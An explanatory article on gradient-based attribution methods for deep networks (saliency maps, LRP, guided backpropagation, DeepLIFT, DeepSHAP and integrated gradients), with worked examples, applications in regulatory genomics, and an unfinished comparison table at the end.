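# Gradient-based attribution for deep networks: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

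## Explaining one prediction with the gradient

Attribution methods explain one prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a number for its share in the output. For a photograph, the numbers form an image that a person can lay over the original. People use these methods to find out what a prediction was based on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalls an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a fault that its correct answers would have hidden.

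Many of these methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes slightly. Gradient maps have faults, and in 2016 and 2017 researchers proposed four methods that repair or replace them: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

### Scores and shares

An image classifier is a function. It takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and returns one score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ that it can recognise. A text classifier does the same once a table has turned each word into numbers. These raw scores are the logits. A last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

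$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A network computes the logits from its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function. In image networks that function is usually the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A convolutional network also slides small filters across the image, and often has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window.

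*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the attribution problem as choosing one output, usually the logit of the correct class, and finding a number $R_i$ for every input feature $x_i$ that gives its contribution to that output. $R_i$ is positive if the feature raises the output and negative if it lowers it. Plotting these numbers over the input image gives a saliency map, or heatmap.

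Put this way, the problem has infinitely many solutions, as Wang and colleagues point out, because one output must be divided among $d$ unknowns. Choosing one requires a further criterion, either a formula that seems natural or a set of axioms (conditions that any reasonable division should meet). The earliest methods took the first approach.

### The saliency map

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient to explain the predictions of any classifier that outputs a probability. With two classes, their "explanation vector" for an input $x_0$ is the gradient at $x_0$ of $p(x)$, the probability of the positive class. A positive entry means that a small increase in that feature would raise the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect.

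They tested it on a Gaussian process classifier (a statistical model, not a neural network) that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. The inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures in each compound. They trained on 2,000 compounds, computed explanation vectors for another 4,512, and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic ranked near the top, and the five known to be detoxifying had an average rank of 138 out of 142. The individual explanations also revealed an exception that a single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden. Epoxide makes most compounds mutagenic, but its gradients were just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it, and steroids are in fact immune to it.

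Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. Their argument starts from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

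$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

A pixel has three entries in $w$, one per colour channel, and the saliency map shows the largest of their absolute values. Small changes to the pixels with high values in the map move the score most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score down to the image. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) note in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* that training uses the same procedure but stops before the input, because it does not need to change the image.

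The score here is the logit rather than the softmax probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave that reason for using the logit in a companion technique, which generates an image that maximises a class's score. They also found that maximising the probability gave visually weaker results.

They also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, although their network had been trained only on image labels, not object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did train for localisation, and 50.0% for their own fully supervised entry the year before, on the same data. So large gradients do gather around objects, but this is weaker evidence that the map explains the prediction. A colour segmentation step spread the thresholded map over the rest of the object, and an entry could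 score well by finding the object whether or not the network relied on it.

### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes with each input, which is different from how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second contributed 10,000. Ranking the investments by their contribution to this total therefore reverses the ranking by gradient.

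The second question calls for each weight multiplied by its value, and for a linear model there is little to dispute: the products $w_i x_i$ add up to the output, apart from the bias. Gradient times input carries this over to a network by multiplying each feature's gradient by the feature's value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Zero is therefore the baseline, the input that represents an absence of signal and against which the method explains the prediction.

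The product of gradient and input is easy to interpret when zero means that a feature is absent. Models of DNA often code each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the other three, so the product keeps only the gradient of the base that is present. The product is harder to interpret for images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the product will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. They add that the product looks sharper than the gradient alone, but that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

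### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a route that makes no mention of gradients. Their method, LRP for short, starts with the output score, calls it "relevance", and hands it down layer by layer so that every layer holds the same total. In the basic rule a neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons below in proportion to what each one fed into it, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight from $i$ to $k$:

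$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If a neuron holds relevance 4 and its two inputs fed it 3 and −1, they receive 6 and −2.

On ReLU networks, the basic relevance rule gives the same result as gradient times input. When a neuron is active, the sum in the denominator equals its activation, provided the sum includes the bias. The relevance at the top equals the top activation, so it cancels the first denominator, and the same cancellation repeats at each layer below. This leaves the input multiplied by the weights along all active paths, and in a ReLU network those weights make up the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, which also covered max-pooling. The equality depends on the ReLU. With sigmoid units, whose output at zero is not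 zero, Ancona and colleagues found that the basic rule differed from gradient times input and gave no meaningful attributions.

LRP is now a family of rules, and the equivalence holds only for the basic one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the choice of rule for each layer as one the user should justify, and classes both LRP and gradient times input as methods with an implicit baseline.

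### Three ways back through a ReLU

Gradient times input changes what happens to the gradient once it has reached the input. Two other early methods change the backward pass itself, and only at the ReLUs. Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives at it from above on the way back. The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $y$ is positive, since a ReLU has slope 1 there and slope 0 below zero. The deconvolutional network ignores $y$ and passes $R$ on if $R$ itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive. With inputs of 2 or −2 and signals of 3 or −3, the rules give:

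| Forward input $y$ | Signal from above $R$ | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used the deconvolutional network to see which pattern in an image excites a given unit in the middle of a network. They set every other activation in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, putting each value back where max-pooling had found it, rectifying, and applying the flipped filters. They rectified because the activations in a ReLU network are never negative, so a valid reconstruction should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that every step except the rectification is identical to computing a gradient.

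Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built a network without max-pooling. The deconvolutional method uses recorded max-pooling positions to guide the signal back, and without them it gave no sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined its condition for blocking the signal with the plain gradient's. The combined rule blocks the signal from neurons that lower the activation under study, and it produced much cleaner images. They acknowledged that neither the deconvolutional rule nor the combined one computes a true gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that both rules can also miss inputs that count against the class, because they discard negative signals.

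### Where the gradient is zero, and where it jumps

The one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ outputs 0 at $x = 0$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, and stays at 1 from there on. Moving the input from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and so is gradient times input, $2 \times 0$. This is saturation, where the feature has already had its full effect and a further small change does not change the output.

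The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation do worse on this function. The ReLU enters the output with a minus sign, so the signal that reaches it in the backward pass is −1, and both methods set negative signals to zero. They therefore assign $x$ zero attribution even at $x = 0.5$, where the plain gradient is 1.

Removing features one at a time does not solve the problem either. Shrikumar and colleagues give a two-input example equivalent to $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. When both inputs are 1, setting either of them to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each looks irrelevant although together they account for all of it. Baehrens and colleagues had already met the same difficulty at the centre of a cluster of data points, where the class probability peaks and the explanation vector is zero. They suggested using second derivatives there, but conceded that no gradient-based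 explanation is meaningful where the probability is flat.

The opposite error occurs at thresholds, where the attribution can jump even though the output barely changes. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.99$, the output and gradient times input are both 0. At $x = 10.01$, the output is 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times input attributes 10.01 to $x$ and leaves −10 to the bias.

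The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to divide a change in output fairly among the inputs. If the features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. In the two-input case, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs, whichever of $i_1$ and $i_2$ is switched first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½, and the shares add up to the whole rise. Ten features already have 3,628,800 possible orders, so any practical method for images has to approximate.

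### Three complaints

Saturation is the most clearly demonstrated problem with gradients, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients address it by measuring the output against a baseline. Another complaint is that raw gradient maps are speckled, with bright pixels that seem scattered at random. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient of one pixel as they moved an image a very short distance towards a slightly noisy copy. A person could not tell the two ends apart and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the pixel's partial derivatives fluctuated sharply. The researchers concluded that much of the speckle may be meaningless local variation in the gradient, which SmoothGrad averages away, though they allowed that the scattered pixels might matter to the network.

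The remaining complaint is that a map can look much the same whichever class it is meant to explain. A class-discriminative map differs from class to class. In the example from *Grad-CAM* (2016), the map for "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog should show the cat and leave out the dog. Not all gradient maps have this fault, though critics sometimes attribute it to them in general. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed maps of a tabby cat for several logits of one trained network. The plain gradient was noisy but changed greatly from logit to logit. The maps from the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation were clean but hardly changed.

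One explanation for guided backpropagation's clean outlines starts from a small convolutional network with random weights, where the map is a sum over many filters. The filters active on an image patch point partly in the patch's direction, so their average resembles the patch. The weights that connect these filters to a class are as often negative as positive, so with the plain gradient the sum cancels into noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero, which brings the sum close to the image itself, for any class. This result does not carry over directly to trained networks, whose weights are not random, but maps from a trained network fit the explanation, and later tests that scrambled a trained network's weights also supported it. The clean outlines in these maps therefore come largely from the input image.

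## DeepLIFT: crediting differences from a baseline

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) can give credit to a feature even when saturation makes its gradient zero. The user chooses a baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference, and the method attributes the change in the output from its baseline value to the changes in the input features. A first version appeared in 2016, and the 2017 version added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

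### Differences and multipliers

DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass. One forward pass runs the baseline through the network and the other runs the actual input, and both record the activation of every neuron. Subtracting the two gives each neuron a difference, $\Delta x = x - x^0$, where $x^0$ is its activation on the baseline. If $t$ is the output to explain, every input $x_i$ receives a contribution $C_{x_i \to t}$, and the contributions must add up to the change in the output:

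$$\sum_i C_{x_i \to t} = \Delta t$$

The authors call this property summation-to-delta. It is the same as completeness, and it applies at every layer as well as at the input.

To pass the credit back, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it:

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}$$

It resembles a derivative, except that it covers the whole distance from the baseline to the input instead of a tiny step. Multipliers also combine the way derivatives do. If inputs $x_i$ feed a layer of neurons $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then

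$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

Under this chain rule, the contributions of the inputs still add up to $\Delta z$. Multiplying the rule by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over the inputs turns its first factor into $\Delta y_j$, because the contributions to each $y_j$ add up to its difference. This leaves $\sum_j m_{y_j \to z}\, \Delta y_j$, which equals $\Delta z$. DeepLIFT therefore needs only a rule for each kind of layer, and one backward pass then gives the contribution of every input.

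### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a linear layer, $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias $b$ is the same in both forward passes, so it cancels in the difference. The Linear rule gives each input the contribution $w_i \Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is the weight $w_i$.

A ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh has only one input, which must therefore receive the whole change. The Rescale rule sets

$$m_{x \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

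This is the average slope of the function between the baseline and the input. When the two are so close that dividing by their difference becomes unstable, the gradient can replace the average slope.

With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, and $h$ for the output of the ReLU, the saturated network $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ has these values:

| Quantity | At the baseline (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Difference |
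|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - i_1 - i_2$, which enters the ReLU | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h$, which leaves the ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier at the ReLU is $-1 / -2 = 0.5$, while the gradient there is 0. The weights into and out of the ReLU are both −1, so each input has the multiplier $(-1)(0.5)(-1) = 0.5$. Each input changed by 1, so its contribution is 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

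The rule also removes the jump at a threshold. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10.01$, with a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input changes by 10.01 and its output by 0.01, so $x$ is credited with 0.01 instead of 10.01 and the bias gets no credit.

### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale can still hide an input that matters. The smaller of two non-negative numbers can be written as $\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. At (3, 1), with a baseline of 0, the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so its multiplier is 1. Its output therefore consists of 3 from $i_1$ and −1 from $i_2$. The network subtracts that output from $i_1$, so $i_1$ contributes $3 - 3 = 0$ and $i_2$ contributes $0 - (-1) = 1$. The smaller input gets all the credit, although setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients also give all the credit to $i_2$ here.

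The RevealCancel rule splits the ReLU's input difference into a positive part $\Delta x^+$ and a negative part $\Delta x^-$. It then measures the effect of each part twice, once alone and once after adding the other, and takes the average:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big]$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big]$$

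Under the RevealCancel rule, $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$ are the Shapley values of the positive and negative parts of the input difference, $\Delta x^+$ and $\Delta x^-$. The multiplier is $\Delta y^+ / \Delta x^+$ for the positive part and $\Delta y^- / \Delta x^-$ for the negative part. In a linear layer, the positive part of the output difference is the sum of the terms $w_i \Delta x_i$ that are above zero, and the negative part is the sum of those below zero.

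At (3, 1), the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. The positive part raises the ReLU from 0 to 3 when added alone and from 0 to 2 when added after the negative part, so the average is $\Delta y^+ = 2.5$. The negative part has no effect when added alone and lowers the ReLU from 3 to 2 when added after the positive part, so the average is $\Delta y^- = -0.5$. Now $i_1$ gets $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $i_2$ gets $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$.

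This extra sensitivity can be a drawback. Suppose a neuron with a bias of −10 receives +12 from some inputs and −5 from others. The total of 7 is below the threshold, so the neuron does not fire, and Rescale assigns nothing to any input. RevealCancel takes into account that +12 would have fired the neuron on its own, so it assigns +1 to the positive inputs and −1 to the negative ones. If totals below the threshold are only noise, those scores are noise too, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale in such cases.

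### Why the target is the logit

Summation-to-delta causes a difficulty when the output is a probability, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. In the 2016 version, Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid applied to $x_1 + x_2$, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. The output at the baseline is 0.5. At (100, 0) it is almost 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, but the two inputs share the rise and get 0.25 each, although $x_1$ adds 100 to the logit in both cases. Scores for the probability would therefore shrink when a prediction has more evidence behind it, making them hard to compare across inputs, so DeepLIFT computes contributions to the logit instead.

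The logit of one class has a weakness of its own, because it ignores the other classes. A pixel that adds 3 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, yet it would get a contribution of 3 to each class. The remedy is to subtract the mean contribution over all $n$ classes:

$$C'_{x \to k} = C_{x \to k} - \frac{C_{x \to 1} + \dots + C_{x \to n}}{n}$$

Here $C_{x \to k}$ is the contribution of $x$ to the logit of class $k$.

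The pixel that adds 3 to every logit now gets 0 for every class. With three classes, a pixel that contributes 4, 1 and 1 gets 2, −1 and −1.

### Tests on digits and simulated DNA

The 2017 paper tests DeepLIFT on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The baseline was an all-zero image, which matches the black background. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for instance an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each attribution method, the researchers took 1,000 images and subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 per image (20%), and measured how far the network's log-odds moved towards the target.

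DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds furthest. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, did no better than gradient times input, and using 10 steps along the line instead of 5 made little difference. The researchers took this to suggest that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon on MNIST. If so, RevealCancel's advantage probably comes from its handling of contributions that cancel, and replacing it with Rescale did make the results worse. However, the test suits DeepLIFT because erasing pixels returns them to the blank background used as the baseline.

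The other experiment used simulated DNA, where the researchers knew which parts of the input mattered. GATA1 and TAL1 are proteins that regulate genes by binding to DNA, each at its own short pattern of letters, or motif. The researchers generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of either motif. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned to detect GATA1, TAL1, and the two together as three separate tasks. The baseline gave each position the background frequencies of the four letters. A good method should give a TAL1 motif a low score for the GATA1 task and high scores for the TAL1 and joint tasks, with stronger matches scoring higher.

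Guided backpropagation times input gave TAL1 motifs positive scores on the GATA1 task, where they are irrelevant. Its scores and those of gradient times input jumped once a match reached a certain strength, then barely changed for stronger matches. This is the threshold problem in practice, and it meant that weak chance matches could score too high. On the joint task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale occasionally gave strong TAL1 matches a score of zero or less. RevealCancel corrected this error on the joint task, which needs both inputs, like $\min$.

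Using RevealCancel at every layer added noise, though. The best results came from using Rescale in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer above them. The researchers suggest that this is because convolutional filters act as motif detectors, and the input to a detector that does not fire may be only noise. DeepLIFT users therefore have to choose a rule for each layer, and the best choice on MNIST was not the best on DNA.

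### When DeepLIFT equals gradient times input

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with Rescale is the same as a backward pass that replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity with the average slope between the baseline and the input. The method then multiplies the result by the difference between the input and the baseline.

DeepLIFT therefore equals gradient times input if the baseline is zero and the network has only ReLUs and no biases. Every neuron then has an activation of zero on the baseline. The average slope of a ReLU is 1 from 0 to a positive number and 0 from 0 to a negative number, the same as its gradient at that number. All these conditions are needed. The two methods disagree on the saturated network, which has a bias of 1. With tanh units and no biases, DeepLIFT still matches the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not gradient times input, because the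 average slope of a tanh differs from its slope at the end point. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, omit both the no-bias condition and the restriction to ReLUs when they summarise the result.

The same reformulation shows how close DeepLIFT is to integrated gradients. For a function of one input, the Rescale multiplier is the average gradient along the path from the baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) accordingly describes Rescale as integrated gradients applied layer by layer. The two can differ over a whole network because average gradients do not obey the chain rule, but Ancona and colleagues found that they usually agreed closely in practice. Because Rescale works layer by layer, it can also produce different attributions for two networks that compute the same function,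 which violates implementation invariance.

Layers that multiply two activations, such as the gates in some recurrent networks, cause a more serious failure. Ancona and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (2, 1), with a baseline of 0, the output rises from 0 to 1. Applying the Rescale rule at the ReLUs and the ordinary gradient at the product gives each input a contribution of 1, for a total of 2, which violates completeness. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT has a rule for products that splits the joint effect of two factors equally, so each input gets 0.5 and the total is correct. The 2017 paper nevertheless lists recurrent networks and max-pooling among its open questions.

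### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) first connected DeepLIFT to Shapley values, showing that DeepLIFT computes them for a linearised version of the network. The 2017 paper accordingly describes the method as a fast approximation. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explain where the approximation enters in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. Rescale finds the exact Shapley value for a nonlinearity's single input, then distributes it among the neurons below as if everything were linear. RevealCancel does the same for two groups of inputs, positive and negative, so it partly accounts for how they interact.

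DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined SHAP values as Shapley values in which an absent feature takes its expected effect over the data, rather than one fixed baseline value. The original DeepSHAP passed Shapley values back through the network with DeepLIFT's multipliers and used the average input as the baseline. It also shared credit properly at a max function, where the 2016 version of DeepLIFT gave all the credit to the largest input. In a test of this case, 52 people read a story in which three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned 5 dollars for the best score. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, and the participants' own division was much closer to these than to DeepLIFT's. The test measured what people find fair, so it is only indirect evidence about what a network computes.

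A single average input is the wrong baseline for SHAP values. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 2$, with two equally likely baselines, −2 and 2. Their average is 0, and the output rises by 2 between there and $x = 2$. But the output is 0 at one baseline and 2 at the other, an average of 1, so the rise above the average output is only 1. Chen and colleagues proved that computing Shapley values against each baseline separately and averaging them gives the correct result. DeepSHAP now averages DeepLIFT scores in this way.

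Averaging over baselines also lets the method credit black pixels, which get no credit from gradient times input or from DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline. On CIFAR10 photographs, DeepLIFT with that baseline gave low scores to dark regions, while DeepSHAP with 1,000 random baselines also highlighted dark parts of the objects. The choice of baselines also determines which comparison the attributions explain. For a 67-year-old man, age and sex were the main reasons for a model's high prediction of 15-year mortality when the comparison group was the general population, but neither mattered much when it was men over 60.

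The scores are still estimates, because the proof applies to exact Shapley values, which DeepLIFT only approximates. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes DeepLIFT as a biased estimator for this reason. DASP is less biased, but it needs at least as many model runs as there are input features, while DeepLIFT needs a fixed number. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), Chen, Lundberg and Lee found that DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than methods that treat the model as a black box and gave explanations of similar quality.

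### Regulatory genomics in 2025 and 2026

DeepLIFT has been used steadily in genomics, the field of its second experiment, because a shuffled sequence makes a natural baseline and biologists want to know which letters of the DNA a model relied on. *Machine learning tools for deciphering the regulatory logic of enhancers*, a 2025 review, calls DeepLIFT state of the art, together with TF-MoDISco, a program that groups high-scoring stretches of DNA into motifs.

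DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco are usually used in sequence. *Distinctive DNA sequence features define epigenetic longevity of inflammatory memory* (2026) trained ChromBPNet, a convolutional network that reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts how accessible the middle of the stretch is to proteins, on data from the peak of an inflammation. The study scored every letter with DeepLIFT, passed the scores to TF-MoDISco, and searched the accessible regions for the motifs it found. The details vary between studies. The study of *ETNet*, a model of interactions between gene-regulating regions, used shuffled sequences that kept the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs as baselines. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* used a modified DeepSHAP and checked whether models trained on different parts of the data gave the same motifs. It dropped the motif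 for the protein Oct4, partly because the motif failed that check.

An additive score cannot show whether two motifs work better together than apart. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing this with experiments on the model, such as inserting motifs into random sequences. *ChromBPNet* did so with the motifs FOS and TEAD. Together they raised the predicted accessibility by more than the sum of their separate effects, but the extra increase was large only when the motifs were six letters apart.

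Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, give the most critical assessment. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, and found that 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half of the papers judged the explanations by eye, and 2.81% tested them in the laboratory. The researchers then compared DeepLIFT with four other methods on three large pretrained models' predictions of where five proteins bind to DNA.

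The methods often disagreed, with an average rank correlation below 0.4 between any two of them across whole sequences. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best on the 20 most important positions, with an overlap of 0.494, measured as shared positions divided by all positions in either list. This means that about 13 of each method's 20 positions were also on the other's list, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the positions.

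In one representative test, with the protein CTCF and one of the models, they masked positions in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction fell. It fell fastest with in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and records the effect, and slowest with DeepLIFT and one other method. Masking resembles in silico mutagenesis, so the test may favour that method. Recovery of known binding sites depended more on the protein than on the method. All five methods found the sites of CTCF, which has a long, distinctive motif, reasonably well, but almost completely failed for SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions with an unusual mix of letters.

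The models in this audit contain attention or gating layers, and the 2017 paper gives no rules for these. The weak result for DeepLIFT may therefore not carry over to convolutional networks such as ChromBPNet. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) tested attribution methods on people's genetic variants rather than regulatory DNA and found that they performed about equally well. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients generally improved when the researchers averaged the scores over noisy copies of the input.

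## Integrated gradients and its axioms

Integrated gradients explains a prediction by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the change in the output among the features, but integrated gradients uses only gradients of the whole function, so it always gives the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) introduced the method and supported it with experiments. Four months later, the same researchers justified it with axioms instead in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

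### What the experiments could not settle

The 2016 work began by studying saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. The researchers took thirty random photographs, scaled each from black to full brightness, and recorded the probability of the top class. The probability levelled off for every photograph, usually by about a fifth of full brightness. The logits levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause. The 2017 Unofficial Google Data Science post *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* shows how little of a prediction the gradient can explain at saturation. The network gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961, but gradient times input, summed over all the pixels, came to only 0.000046.

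Integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient in two tests. In the first, the researchers took 150 images and blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels in each (10% of the image), 100 at a time. The class probability fell further with pixels ranked by integrated gradients than with pixels ranked by the gradient. They warned that such images look unnatural, and that the score may fall because the network never saw anything like them in training. In the second test, integrated gradients put a larger share of its attribution inside human-drawn boxes around the objects than the gradient did in 82 of 100 images. But a network may legitimately use an object's surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly, and the method would score lower for showing this. The researchers also inspected many maps by eye, which they admitted was subjective and open to cherry-picking.

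Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concluded in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) that no test they could think of would show whether a bad result came from a faulty attribution method, a model that behaves strangely, or artefacts from altering the data. They therefore asked which properties any reasonable method should have, and designed integrated gradients to have them.

### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

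**Sensitivity** requires that if a baseline and an input differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this for $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where the function is saturated.

**Implementation invariance** requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. A large network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training from different starting weights can produce different final weights that compute the same function. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) argues that these differences should not change the attributions. The plain gradient meets this requirement because it depends only on the function.

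DeepLIFT has the opposite strengths. Its baseline gives it sensitivity, but a pair of small networks shows that its Rescale rule is not implementation-invariant:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ are equal, and so are the outputs. If $x_1$ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives nothing positive in either network, and both output 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule works as follows:

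| Quantity | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the outer ReLU at the baseline | −1 | 0 |
| Input to the outer ReLU at (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the outer ReLU's input | 2 | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplier at the outer ReLU | 0.5 | 1 |
| Part of the input change that comes from $x_1$ | 3 | 2 |
| Part of the input change that comes from $x_2$ | −1 | −1 |
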